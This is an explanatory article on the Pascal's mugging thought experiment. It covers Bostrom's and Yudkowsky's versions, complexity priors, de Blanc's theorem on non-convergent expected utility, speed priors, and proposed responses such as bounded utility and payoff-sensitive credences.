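# Pascal's Mugging: The Thought Experiment and the Proposed Ways Out

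## What is Pascal's mugging?

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A stranger promises an enormous but finite benefit, or threatens an enormous but finite harm, and asks for a small payment. The victim thinks the stranger is almost certainly lying. But on the standard theory of rational choice, a tiny chance of a large enough benefit outweighs a small certain loss, and the stranger can promise as large a benefit as he likes. The theory therefore favours paying, but most people who hear the story think paying would be a mistake. The name alludes to Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that belief in God is a good bet.

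### The dialogue in the alley

The philosopher Nick Bostrom tells the story as a short dialogue in *Pascal's mugging* (2009). The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to pay Pascal double the value of his wallet tomorrow if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal declines, and declines ten times the value too. Asked how likely he thinks it is that the mugger will keep his promise, Pascal says one in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the value, which is 20,000 livres because the wallet holds 10. Pascal sensibly replies that the mugger might conceivably turn up with 100 livres but probably does not own 20,000, so the chance of payment is much lower for the larger sum.

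The mugger now claims to have magical powers. He says he is an Operator of the Seventh Dimension who can grant any finite amount of money or happiness, and he offers his pale face, dark eyes and black clothes as evidence. Pascal puts the probability that the man has such powers at one in a quadrillion (10^-15), and the probability that he both has them and will use them to keep any promise he makes that night, however extravagant, at one in 10 quadrillion (10^-16). This means that if the powers were real, Pascal would see a one in ten chance of the man keeping his word.

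A figure like 10^-16 is a credence, the probability that a person gives to a claim. Pascal's prior is the credence he held before he took in the black clothes and the talk of other dimensions. Such evidence can raise or lower his credence. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) includes a sequel in which Pascal tells his friend Arnauld about the evening. He expects tomorrow's mugger to look a little different, so he expects to give that mugger's claim a different credence, perhaps 10^-12 or 10^-20.

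The mugger's argument also needs a utility scale, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. Bostrom's Pascal measures utility in happy days of life, so one happy day is worth 1 util and two are worth 2. His wallet is worth as much to him as one happy day, or 1 util.

The usual way to evaluate such a deal is to calculate its expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, illustrate this with a coin toss that pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. For someone who cares only about the money and values every dollar equally, the bet is worth half of 10 minus half of 1, or 4.5, and declining is worth 0, so they should take the bet.

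The mugger does the same calculation for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. At a probability of 10^-16, a fair exchange would be ten quadrillion (10^16) happy days, because 10^-16 × 10^16 = 1. He then offers a hundred times as much, 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) happy days.

| | Mugger keeps his word (probability 10^-16) | Mugger does not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over the wallet | 10^18 − 1 | −1 | 99 |
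| Keep the wallet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The promised days add 10^-16 × 10^18 = 100 utils to the deal's expected utility, and losing the wallet subtracts 1. Pascal admits he can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands it over.

The figures hardly matter. If p is the credence, u the promised utility and c the price, paying has the higher expected utility whenever p × u > c, or equivalently u > c/p. As long as p is above zero, c/p is finite, so the mugger can promise more than that. If Pascal had given a credence of one in 10^30, an offer of 10^32 days would have given him the same return.

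The mugger's demand doesn't have to be small. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* includes joining the mugger's cult and helping him bomb some buildings among its examples. The argument doesn't require a mugger, either. Hájek and Jackson suggest picking a stranger out of a crowd in a stadium. There is some minute chance that this person would also repay a wallet with an astronomical reward, so by the same arithmetic Pascal should give them his, and then do it again with somebody else.

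Bostrom's mugger succeeds partly because of the order in which he asks his questions. Russell's Arnauld describes a gang that uses the same method, learning the victim's utilities and credence before naming the reward. In *Waging War on Pascal’s Mugger*, Kaczmarek deliberately builds his own version differently, because Bostrom's mugger has Pascal fix the probability independently of what he is about to promise. By agreeing to one credence for any promise, Pascal gives up the reply that worked against the offer of 20,000 livres.

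He grants four other things. His utility is finite for every outcome but has no upper bound. It is proportional to the number of happy days he gets, so 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000. He is not risk-averse, and he does not discount the future, so a happy day a million years away counts as much as one next week.

The mugger remarks that he does not need the last two, though they make things easier. It is also convenient, but not essential, that value be proportional to the number of days. Suppose that the value of extra days tailed off, so that a hundred times as many days were only ten times as good. The offer of 10^18 days would then be worth 10^9 utils, far too little at a credence of 10^-16, but an offer of 10^36 days would restore the whole surplus. But if no number of happy days could be worth more than a trillion utils, the most Pascal could expect from the deal would be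 a ten-thousandth of a util, and he would keep his wallet.

### Five dollars or 3^^^^3 lives

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and rationality, coined the name in a post on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, two years before Bostrom's dialogue. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes someone who demands five dollars. He says that unless he gets the money, he will use magic powers from outside the Matrix (the simulated world of the film) to run a program that simulates and kills 3^^^^3 people.

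The carets stand for a notation of the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote it with upward arrows. Multiplication is repeated addition, and raising to a power is repeated multiplication. Knuth (1976), in *Mathematics and Computer Science*, carried the series on, with each further arrow repeating the operation before it. For threes it begins like this:

- 3^3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27
- 3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987
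- 3^^^3 = 3^^(3^^3), a tower of powers, 3^(3^(3^…)), that is 7,625,597,484,987 threes high
- 3^^^^3 = 3^^^(3^^^3), a chain of double-arrow operations with 3^^^3 threes in it

The second line is a tower of three threes. A tower of four threes has about 3.6 trillion digits. For comparison, Knuth calculated that fewer than 10^125 cubes, each smaller than a proton, would fill the known universe. He wrote that 10^^^^3 seemed to him beyond human comprehension, but also that it was very small as finite numbers go, since almost all of them are larger.

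Yudkowsky wanted a number like this because it is short to write down. Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, has a formal version called Solomonoff induction. It measures a hypothesis by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it, and halves the prior probability for every extra bit. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits to state starts out at about one in a million. The program's running time and memory use don't affect the prior. Adding one more arrow to the number therefore adds only a few bits, which makes the threat a few times less probable but increases the number of victims by a vastly larger factor.

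Yudkowsky grants that the mugger's story is far more complicated than it sounds. A full statement of it would have to describe an outer world with enough computing power and an operator there who is in contact with the mugger, so its prior probability is tiny. But even if that probability were a decimal point followed by enough zeros to fill a Bible and then a 1, multiplying it by 3^^^^3 would still give, for all practical purposes, 3^^^^3.

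He asked how a reasoner that strictly follows two respectable rules, using a simplicity prior and maximising expected utility, could keep tiny probabilities of vast stakes from deciding everything it does. The problem goes deeper than single bad decisions, since the sum that defines expected utility may not converge. He had an AI in mind. A person would dismiss the threat and assume that the mugger is a philosopher trying to get five dollars. An AI built on those two rules alone would have nothing else to go by, and the slightest imbalance among its tiny probabilities would outweigh the fate of the Earth in its decisions.

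Yudkowsky did not intend to pay either. He wrote that he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality, but he could not name the principle behind his refusal. He considered penalising hypotheses that require huge computations, but called this a hack. The same penalty would favour the theory that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop takes less computing.

### How the versions differ

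In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky complained that Bostrom's number is too small to make the point, since he would put the chance that a random stranger controls the universe below one in 10^18. Even a googol lives (10^100) might not be enough, because a story that takes more than 332 bits to spell out has a prior probability below 2^-332, or about 10^-100. That defence fails against a googolplex, which is a 1 followed by a googol zeros, because the story would have to take roughly a googol bits to spell out, and nobody can seriously maintain that it does.

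This is fair for Yudkowsky's own question, but it underrates Bostrom's mugger, who chose 10^18 only to fit the probability Pascal gave him. If Pascal had been more sceptical, the mugger would have promised more. Both muggers need a credence that does not shrink as fast as the stakes grow, and they get it in different ways. In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal concedes it by giving the same probability for every promise, which a more careful man could have refused to do. Yudkowsky's reasoner cannot refuse, because the length of the description fixes the prior, and the description stays short even as the number becomes enormous.

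Bostrom's mugger makes a promise, while Yudkowsky's makes a threat. The difference doesn't matter to an expected utility calculation, which only compares the outcomes of paying and refusing. Yudkowsky switched to an offer in *Pascal's Muggle*, where the stranger will save 3^^^^3 people for five dollars. Giving in to threats may encourage more of them, but that is a reason not to make a habit of paying, and it doesn't change the value of a single deal.

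The versions also differ in who would benefit. Bostrom's Pascal would enjoy the happy days himself, although the mugger adds that the trade would also help some orphans of the Seventh Dimension. In Yudkowsky's story the lives at stake are other people's, as they are in Kaczmarek's, where a shifty man offers to save a quadrillion people in another dimension for some pocket change. This makes the case harder to dismiss, because it is less comfortable to say that other people's deaths stop adding to the loss beyond some number than to say that you have no use for 10^18 more days of life.

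In Pascal's Wager, the original argument for believing in God, the reward is infinite, and infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity. Two of the main objections in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* rely on this. One is that rival gods could also offer infinite rewards, which leaves a tie. The other is that tossing a coin to decide whether to believe has the same infinite expected value as believing. But Bostrom's mugger tells Pascal that his powers are finite. With finite stakes, halving the probability of a reward halves its expected value, and two options tie only if their expected values happen to be equal.

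### Where to object

The mugger's argument depends on the inequality p × u > c, and the responses differ in what they would change in it.

Many of the proposed ways out dispute the probabilities. One proposal is that credence should fall as fast as the promised reward grows, which Pascal started to say about the 20,000 livres and which *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* defends. Another is that it is improbable from the outset that any one person could affect so many others. A third is that the calculation omits the equally remote chance of a similar reward for those who refuse. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) makes this last argument with a "many muggers" reply modelled on the many gods objection. On all these views, expected utility is the right rule, but Pascal applied it with the wrong numbers.

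One can instead leave p alone and limit u, so that no outcome is worth more than a certain amount, however many happy days or lives it contains. This differs from changing the rule itself, for example by ignoring probabilities below some threshold, and Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, discusses the two in separate chapters. If utility is limited, Pascal still counts the long shot, but it cannot be worth much. With a threshold, he ignores it no matter how much it is worth, even though he still believes that it has one chance in 10^16. Kaczmarek would also change the rule, but would let people ignore outlandish possibilities rather than merely improbable ones. Other proposals give extra weight to bad outcomes or rank acts by their median outcome.

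The remaining responses consider a general policy for dealing with muggers. Russell's Pascal and Arnauld stop asking whether to accept one offer and ask which plan to adopt today for all the muggers who may turn up tomorrow, given that Pascal is bound to misjudge very small probabilities. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post worried that once word got around that someone pays muggers, anyone could control that person by naming a big enough number.

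Another option is to change nothing. Hájek and Jackson report that some philosophers, after considering what it would take to reject this conclusion, find it easier to accept that a tiny chance of a vast good can outweigh a modest good that is certain.

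## Why does a very low credence not settle the matter?

Pascal's credence of one in 10 quadrillion was generous. A sceptic could reply that Pascal should have so little credence in the claims of a man who talks about the Seventh Dimension that no promise the man made could matter. Whether anyone can hold a credence that low depends on how priors are assigned. The best-developed account of this is the complexity prior used in Solomonoff induction.

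### A prior made of coin tosses

If a computer reads its program one bit at a time and a fair coin toss decides each bit, the chance of producing one particular n-bit program is 2^-n, or one in 8 for a three-bit program. In *Algorithmic Information Theory*, Hutter (2007) defines the Solomonoff probability of a string of data as the chance that the computer's output starts with that string. This probability is the sum of 2^-l(p) over every program p with such an output, where l(p) is the program's length in bits. The shortest programs contribute most, so the sum is roughly 2^-K, where K, the Kolmogorov complexity of the data, is the length of the shortest such program.

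Each program is a hypothesis about how the world produces what we observe. Short programs get more weight, following Occam's razor, but long ones still get some, following Epicurus's principle of keeping every explanation that fits the data. The weights add up to at most 1 because the computer's language doesn't allow one complete program to be the beginning of another.

The choice of computer makes little difference. Switching to another universal computer changes the complexity of any string by no more than a fixed number of bits. A sceptic could pick a language in which magic powers take an extra thousand bits to describe, but this would only divide the prior probability of the mugger's claim by 2^1000, and he could offset that by naming a bigger number.

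Very small priors are also ordinary. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky suggests tossing a coin 20 times and writing down the sequence. Before the tosses, that exact sequence had a probability of about one in a million. Afterwards you believe it occurred, because what you saw is more than a million times more probable if the coin landed that way than if it did not (this is the likelihood ratio). A reasoner who refused to consider anything with a prior of 2^-20 could never learn which sequence came up.

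### Sixty bits and a googolplex

The prior has to be around 1/N or lower to offset a promise of N lives, so the mugger's story would have to take at least log2 N bits to state.

| Promise | Length of story that offsets it |
|---|---|
| 10^18 (Bostrom's happy days) | 60 bits |
| 10^80 (about the number of atoms within range of our telescopes) | 266 bits |
| A googol, 10^100 | 332 bits |
| A googolplex, 10^(10^100) | 3.3 × 10^100 bits |

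The first row shows why Yudkowsky complains that Bostrom's number is too small to demonstrate the problem. Sixty bits is less than eight letters of ordinary computer text, and the mugger's full story would surely be longer. Even if the story took exactly 60 bits, the promise would be worth 10^18 × 2^-60, or about 0.87 utils, which is less than the wallet is worth. A plain complexity penalty is therefore enough to justify refusing that offer. Yudkowsky thinks it works just as well for ordinary hypotheses about the visible universe, with its 10^80 atoms.

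With a googolplex, however, the number of lives grows far faster than the prior shrinks. A program can compute a googol by raising 10 to the power of 100, and a googolplex by then raising 10 to the power of the result. Suppose that the extra step adds 20 bits to the program. The prior falls by a factor of about a million, but the number of lives grows by a factor of 10^(10^100 − 100). Even a story a million bits long, the length of a novella, would lower the prior only enough to subtract 301,030 from the googol in the exponent of the expected number of lives. As Yudkowsky puts it, the penalty is a single exponential, and it takes at least two exponentiations to outrun it.

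The complexity prior penalizes most large numbers for their size. Hutter notes that most numbers have no description shorter than their own binary digits, and N has about log2 N digits. For a typical N the penalty is therefore about 1/N or a little more severe, so the expected value of a promise of N lives is no higher when N is huge than when it is small. This would be enough to defeat the mugging if the mugger had to draw N at random, but he will pick one of the rare numbers that are enormous and easy to describe.

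Solomonoff induction works very well as a theory of prediction, which makes the failure surprising. Yudkowsky's explanation is that no hypothesis can give an observation a probability above 1. A long program with a tiny weight can therefore shift a prediction by only a tiny amount, and the sum over all programs converges quickly. Utilities have no upper limit unless someone imposes one.

The known guarantees for decisions also depend on a ceiling on losses. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a limit on how much a reasoner loses by not knowing the true hypothesis in advance, with each loss scaled to between 0 and 1. If the true hypothesis had a prior of w, and someone who knew it would have lost nothing, the reasoner's total expected loss over an unlimited future is at most 2 ln(1/w). For a hypothesis that takes 100 bits to state, the limit is about 139 units. But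 this scaling requires a worst possible loss, and there is none for someone who thinks that each further death is as bad as the one before.

### De Blanc's theorem

Yudkowsky discussed a version of the problem with Peter de Blanc in the summer of 2006. De Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that the problem is general.

His agent faces an unknown environment, which takes a number as input and returns a number as output. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and wants to know the expected utility of a new one, k. De Blanc makes three assumptions:

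- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function (one that some program can calculate) that fits the results so far.
- Each of these has a positive probability, and a computable rule gives a positive lower bound for it. The probabilities themselves need not be computable, which is just as well, since Solomonoff's are not.
- The utility of outputs is unbounded, and its absolute value never falls below some unbounded computable function. Any unbounded utility function that is itself computable meets this condition.

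The expected utility of k is the sum, over all hypotheses f, of p(f) × U(f(k)). The sum converges only if its terms approach zero. De Blanc shows that infinitely many terms have an absolute value of at least 1, so the sum does not converge.

He first numbers all programs and defines B(x) as the largest output that any program numbered up to x gives on input k, ignoring programs that never finish. B resembles the Busy Beaver numbers, which measure the most that a program of a given size can do before it halts. Like them, it grows too fast for any computable function to stay above it.

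To see why, suppose that some computable function stayed ahead of B from a certain point on. Adding a constant would give a computable function F that is above B everywhere. By a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene, a program can use its own number, so some program, number m, outputs F(m). That program is among those numbered up to m, so B(m) is at least F(m), which contradicts F being above B everywhere. Every computable function therefore falls below B infinitely often.

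De Blanc then turns the programs with these record outputs into hypotheses about the world. For each j, he builds an environment around the program that achieves B(j). The environment reproduces every result the agent has already seen. For any other input, it searches through the possible outputs until it finds one whose utility is at least B(j) in absolute value. The environment is computable and fits the data, so the agent has to give it some credence. Because the construction is mechanical, there is a computable function q such that this credence is always at least 1/q(j). But B exceeds q infinitely often, and whenever it does, the environment has a utility of at least q(j) in absolute value and a probability of at least 1/q(j), so the product of the two is at least 1.

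On Pascal's scale, each of these terms is at least as big as the value of his wallet, so however many hypotheses he has added up, there is always another that will move the total by at least that much.

De Blanc concludes that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. A bounded function's expected utilities converge because if every outcome has a utility between −M and M, so does any weighted average of those utilities.

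The second assumption allows for penalties far harsher than 2^-n. A reasoner could set the minimum credence of the nth program at 1/3^^^n, and the theorem would still apply, because a program can calculate that number. A stricter complexity penalty therefore doesn't avoid the problem as long as the minimum credences follow a computable rule and stay above zero.

A comment on Paul Christiano's *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* suggests a shorter argument for the same result. It uses the St. Petersburg game, in which the prize is 2 utils with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. A short program could draw a target utility from this distribution and then search for an outcome at least that good. If its prior is 2^-200, it contributes 2^-200 times infinity to the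 agent's expected utility, which is still infinite.

### Undefined sums without a mugger

De Blanc's proof does not require a mugger, since the new input could be handing over a wallet, keeping it, or walking home by a different street. Bostrom's mugger calculated expected utilities of 99 for paying and 0 for refusing by considering only whether he would keep his word. Once Pascal includes every computable hypothesis, neither act has a defined expected utility.

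This means the mugger can no longer show that paying has the higher expected utility. But even if Pascal refuses, he still has no expected utilities for anything else he might do that evening. Yudkowsky describes a regress in which scenarios where our slightest action affects 3^^4 people outweigh all ordinary considerations, and even remoter scenarios with 3^^5 people outweigh those.

If Pascal compares two acts within each hypothesis and adds up only the differences, the sum can still fail to converge. De Blanc's construction is easy to adapt so that one act leads to the enormous outcome and the other to something ordinary.

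If there are arbitrarily good outcomes but a limit to how bad things can get, the sums may be infinite rather than undefined. That isn't much better, because if every act has infinite expected utility, then doubling the probability of all the good outcomes makes no improvement, as Christiano observes. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, point out that people with such preferences cannot value the St. Petersburg game the same as any actual outcome, and would prefer the unplayed game to whatever prize they had won.

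The 2007 theorem concerns a single choice. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends it to an agent that acts repeatedly, following a policy that selects each action based on all its past actions and perceptions. The agent's utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of its perceptions. Under similar assumptions about computability, if that utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or plus infinity. If the utility has no lower limit, every policy's expected utility is undefined or minus infinity, and if it has neither limit, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

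Experience can't have lowered such an agent's credence in the troublesome environments below its starting value. Each of these environments would have produced exactly what the agent has perceived so far, and by Bayes' rule, evidence that is certain under a hypothesis can't make that hypothesis less probable.

De Blanc himself questions the assumption that utility depends only on perceptions. He compares it to assuming that people care about their perception of their family and friends instead of about the family and friends. The assumption fits Bostrom's Pascal, who would live through the happy days he is promised, but not the target of Yudkowsky's mugger, who would never perceive the 3^^^^3 people at risk. De Blanc leaves the question open for utilities that depend on more than perceptions. Yudkowsky's less formal argument still applies to them, because a short program can simulate a vast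 number of people whether or not the agent sees them.

De Blanc lists three other ways out. The first is to use an uncomputable utility function. In his example, an agent values a sequence of perceptions at the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. This utility has no upper limit, yet every policy has a finite expected utility. The example proves that the word "computable" is needed in the theorem, but it is of little use to Pascal, because his utility is a count of happy days, which is computable. The second is to exclude some computable environments, which means giving them a probability of zero that no evidence could ever raise. The third, which de Blanc considers perhaps the simplest, is to limit utility.

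Hutter's AIXI, the best-known formal model of a universal agent, has such a limit built in. It combines a version of Solomonoff's prior with the rule of maximising expected reward, and it discounts later rewards so that the total stays finite. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, generalise AIXI to any continuous utility function and prove that an optimal policy exists. Their result is consistent with de Blanc's, because a continuous function of the agent's history is always bounded when there are finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step. Pascal's undiscounted count of happy days is not continuous, because two lives could be identical for the first million years and still differ by any number of happy days afterwards.

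### Charging for computation

A short program can simulate 3^^^^3 people, but it must run for a very long time. An obvious remedy is to penalise running time as well. Leonid Levin defined a measure of complexity that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so doubling the time adds one bit. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) build a prior on this measure by dividing each program's usual weight of 2^-length by the number of steps it takes. They prove that the strings of data that take more than t steps to compute have a total probability of at most 1/t.

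Dividing each program's prior weight by its running time stops Yudkowsky's mugger. Simulating N people takes at least N steps, so the credence in his threat is below 1/N and the expected number of victims is less than one, whatever N he names. Expected utility also converges if utility never grows faster than running time, because each program then contributes at most a constant times 2^-length, and the 2^-length weights add up to no more than 1. De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply because the prior has no computable lower bound, since no computable function limits how long a program of a given length can run before it halts.

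The remedy depends on value taking time to compute. A program can print a t-digit number in roughly t steps, so an agent that valued the number itself would face payoffs of around 10^t with a penalty of only 1/t.

A similar penalty for memory would be even weaker. The mugger could simulate his victims one after another in the same memory, keeping only a count of how many he had simulated. Counting to N takes about log2 N bits, so the penalty would divide 3^^^^3 only by about its own logarithm, leaving a number still far too large for Pascal to offset.

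Yudkowsky had a different objection, that such penalties distort beliefs about the world. One of his examples was a painted backdrop in place of galaxies, and another was his own mind. A coarse simulation of one human mind takes exponentially less computation than real quantum physics, and he asked whether he should therefore conclude that he is probably living in such a simulation.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, the computer scientist who introduced the speed prior, accepts something close to this. He argues in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* that the fastest way of computing any observer essentially determines that observer's most likely instances. In *The New AI* (2003), he reasons that if a machine is computing our universe, it plausibly has limited resources, so things that take longer to compute should be rarer. He goes on to predict that large-scale quantum computers will not work well.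 This at least makes the penalty a claim about the world that experiments could count against. But someone who sees no reason to think that the universe runs on a machine with limited resources would be adopting the penalty only to avoid the mugging.

The damage to ordinary predictions may be small. Filan and colleagues consider data that a fixed rule generates, where the time needed to compute the data grows no faster than some power of its length. They show that the number of errors their prior makes on such data grows only with the logarithm of the number of predictions.

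But a backdrop that matched the data from every telescope would give the same predictions as real galaxies, so predictive success cannot show which of them is there. Suppose that the galaxies took 10^40 times as much computing. The prior would penalize them by 133 bits, and no observation could offset that penalty. A reasoner with this prior would therefore believe in the backdrop unless it took at least 133 more bits to describe than the galaxies. Anyone who cares about people who might live in those galaxies would then be dismissing them, like the mugger's victims, because they take so much computing.

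## Should belief in a promise fall as the promised reward grows?

A penalty on computing time makes vast promises less credible indirectly, through a theory about how the universe is computed. Pascal could also lower his credence directly, as he did when the offer rose to 20,000 livres. A credence that keeps falling as the promised reward grows is payoff-sensitive. If it falls fast enough, the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer.

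### The player who goes first

Baumann (2009) opens *Counting on numbers*, his reply to Bostrom, with a game in which two players each name a number and the higher number wins. Few people would want to go first. In his second game, the first player names n, the second names m, and the second player wins if m × 1/n is greater than 1. This is equivalent to the first game, because m × 1/n is greater than 1 exactly when m is greater than n.

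In the second game, Bostrom's Pascal goes first. He tells the mugger that his credence is 1/10^16, and the mugger then offers 10^18. According to *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, Baumann's remedy is to let the credence depend on the amount promised, so Pascal would wait for the offer before assigning it a probability.

The mistake concerns the order of quantifiers, which are words like "every" and "some". *Pascal’s Mugging and the Order of Quantification* compares "everybody likes somebody" with "there is somebody whom everybody likes". The first can be true when the second is false. In the same way, Pascal can give every promise some credence above zero without having a single minimum above zero that applies to all of them. The mugger gets that single minimum by asking about "any promise".

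If the wallet is worth c utils to Pascal and the mugger promises him x utils for it, Pascal should refuse when his credence in the promise, p(x), is below c/x. The inequality must hold for every x, or the mugger will pick one for which it fails. If the wallet and a happy day are each worth 1 util, Pascal's credence in a promise of 10^18 happy days must be below 10^-18, and this limit halves each time the promise doubles.

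Ordinary experience supports some decline in belief as the reward grows. A scheme that turns $10 into $20 is easier to believe than one that turns it into $200, because the money has to come from somewhere. A mugger who stepped outside a simulation to carry out his threat would presumably have finite resources there too. In the comments on *Pascal’s Mugging and the Order of Quantification*, a reader asked whether the probability falls fast enough to offset the larger reward. The author doubted that anyone could prove it, but it seemed reasonable that, in so strange a situation, a claim to do ten times as much is at least ten times less likely to be true.

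Even this is doubtful when the mugger claims magic powers, because a real Operator of the Seventh Dimension would use the same powers to keep a small promise as a large one. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* therefore rejects Baumann's remedy, because Pascal's credence should depend on how likely the powers are to exist, regardless of the amount promised.

One commenter argues that you should revise your credence when you hear what the mugger is promising, because promises differ so much in kind. Suppose you put the chance that he will deliver on any promise at one in 10^30, and he then promises an easy card trick. You should now expect him to succeed, with a probability of perhaps 0.8. The commenter is right about the card trick, but the mugger could do it without magic, so it doesn't follow that, among promises only magic could keep, larger ones are proportionally less credible.

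Bostrom's numbers illustrate how much less credible larger promises would have to be. Pascal's credence that the mugger has the powers he claims is 10^-15. To stay below the ceiling for 10^18 days, Pascal has to think that even a real Operator would deliver them less than one time in 1,000. He might well think so, since an Operator could be stingy or a liar. But the limit keeps shrinking as the offers grow. For 10^30 days it is one in 10^15, so Pascal would have to be almost certain that the man wouldn't deliver even if he had the powers.

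Keeping p(x) below c/x for every x also forces Pascal to assign zero credence to the claim that the mugger can and will deliver any finite amount he names. That claim implies that the mugger will deliver x, so Pascal's credence in it cannot exceed p(x), and zero is the only credence below c/x for every x. Pascal could avoid this if a bigger number were itself evidence of lying, but that evidence would have to grow stronger in proportion to the number, without limit.

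### Do the probabilities have to add up to one?

There are infinitely many amounts the mugger could pay out, and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so the probabilities must shrink towards zero as the payouts grow. But they can shrink too slowly to offset that growth. For example, the possible payouts could be 3^^1, 3^^2, 3^^3 and so on, with the nth having a probability of 2^-n. These probabilities add up to exactly 1, but they only halve at each step, while the payouts far more than double.

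| n | Payout, 3^^n | Probability, 2^-n | Payout × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 27 | 1/4 | 6.75 |
| 3 | about 7.6 trillion | 1/8 | about 950 billion |
| 4 | a number with about 3.6 trillion digits | 1/16 | still about 3.6 trillion digits |

The argument does work in one special case, when Pascal never considers a larger number of days more probable than a smaller one. Each number from 1 to x has a probability of at least p(x), and there are x of them, so x × p(x) can be at most 1. No payout would therefore add more than 1 util, the value of the wallet, to his expectation. This limit doesn't apply to the probabilities in the table because they skip nearly all the numbers in between. A complexity prior has a similar shape, with peaks at the numbers that are easy to describe.

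Perhaps those peaks should count against the mugger. In the discussion of *Pascal’s Mugging and Bayes*, one commenter argues that someone inventing a threat is likely to choose a round number of victims, which a real universe is unlikely to contain. Another replies that a mugger who can kill any number of people can kill 3^^^^3. The roundness may still be evidence of invention, but it is weak because an honest Operator announcing a huge number would also have to choose one he could say.

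The argument also adds up the wrong probabilities. "He will deliver exactly 100 days" and "he will deliver exactly 200 days" exclude each other, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. But Pascal needs the probability that the mugger would keep a promise of 100 days if he made it, and the same for a promise of 200 days. Both could be high, and for an honest man with enough money both would equal 1. So Bostrom's Pascal can give every promise a 10^-16 chance of being kept without breaking any law of probability.

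A stronger requirement, that expected utility converge, does impose a limit. *Unconditionally Convergent Expected Utility* points out that either the probability that a threat is carried out or the probability that it is made at all must then fall faster than the threatened harm grows. But the second option doesn't help someone who has already heard the threat.

### Pascal negotiates

Hiller and Hasan continue Bostrom's dialogue with a more careful Pascal. When the mugger asks for Pascal's credence that he will keep any promise, Pascal objects that the promise might be to bake a round square cake. The mugger agrees to promise only what is possible, and Pascal offers a range, from one in 10 quadrillion down to "infinitesimally above zero". The mugger wants a definite lower limit, but also says he can deliver any finite amount. Pascal sees that whoever names his number second will win, so he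 won't quote odds until he hears the reward.

The mugger asks for a function instead, with a credence for each possible number of days x. Pascal suggests:

p(x) = 1 / (10^6 × (x + 1,000))

This gives one day of bliss a chance of about one in a billion. For any x, the chance of receiving x utils is less than one in x million, so the expected gain is always less than a millionth of a util. This Pascal would therefore agree only if the mugger asked for something worth less than a millionth of a happy day, which is under a tenth of a second of happiness.

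But the mugger now asks what the deal is worth before he has named an amount. To work this out, Pascal also needs the probability of each promise being made, and he chooses 2^-x, so that a promise of one day has a probability of 1/2, two days 1/4, and so on. The value of the deal is the sum, over every n from 1 up, of

n / (2^n × 10^6 × (n + 1,000))

Direct summation gives about 2 × 10^-9 utils (the paper prints 1 × 10^-9). Pascal keeps his wallet.

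The mugger's Boss walks into the alley and says she has arranged that whenever he would promise x days, 2^x others like him will silently promise the same number. Pascal has no reason to trust them less than the mugger, so he has to multiply each term of the sum by 2^n. This cancels the 2^n in the denominator and leaves n / (10^6 × (n + 1,000)). As n grows, the terms rise towards one millionth, so roughly every million of them add another util, and the sum grows without bound. Pascal protests that the story about the helpers is crazy and gives it one chance in 1,000 quadrillion (10^18), but the sum is still infinite after he divides it by that number.

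The offer reminds Pascal of the St. Petersburg game, in which he has just staked a million rubles and got back four rubles. The mugger thinks his own offer is harder to dismiss. A St. Petersburg player can doubt that the house could pay the largest prizes, but Pascal has already included his doubts about the mugger in the calculation. The offer is also always open, since Pascal could wire the money at any time.

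Pascal then changes his function. Given 2^x helpers, he now puts the chance that any one promise of x days is kept at 1 / (10^6 × (2^x + 1,000)). The sum converges again, and after he divides it by 10 quadrillion because the helpers are implausible, it is below 10^-23 utils.

The sum is small only because Pascal thinks the mugger is unlikely to promise much. Once the mugger has named a large x, Pascal's 2^x helpers each promise x days with a credence of about 1 / (10^6 × 2^x), so together they are worth about x/10^6 utils. Dividing by 10 quadrillion leaves x/10^22, so an offer of 10^24 days would be worth 100 utils, and Pascal would have to pay.

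Pascal could have done better by applying his first function to the total on offer, now x × 2^x days, instead of to x. His expected gain would then have stayed below a millionth of a util, however many helpers there were. Using the total makes sense because the helpers all belong to the same unlikely story. The Boss succeeds by dividing one enormous promise into many smaller ones and having Pascal judge each by its own size.

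Hiller and Hasan's mugger has a different complaint, that the new function is ad hoc. Pascal was content with the old one until it told him to pay, and he admits that he has no idea what the function should look like apart from wanting the sum to converge. He sums up his position as a choice between four bad options:

- He can give a credence that never drops below some positive figure, and the mugger will promise enough to outweigh it.
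- He can let his credence fall at the same rate as the rewards rise, and the Boss will make the sum diverge.
- He can let it fall exponentially faster and keep revising it as he hears more, which is ad hoc.
- He can refuse to give probabilities at all, but then he has to wonder what else he should refuse to give them for.

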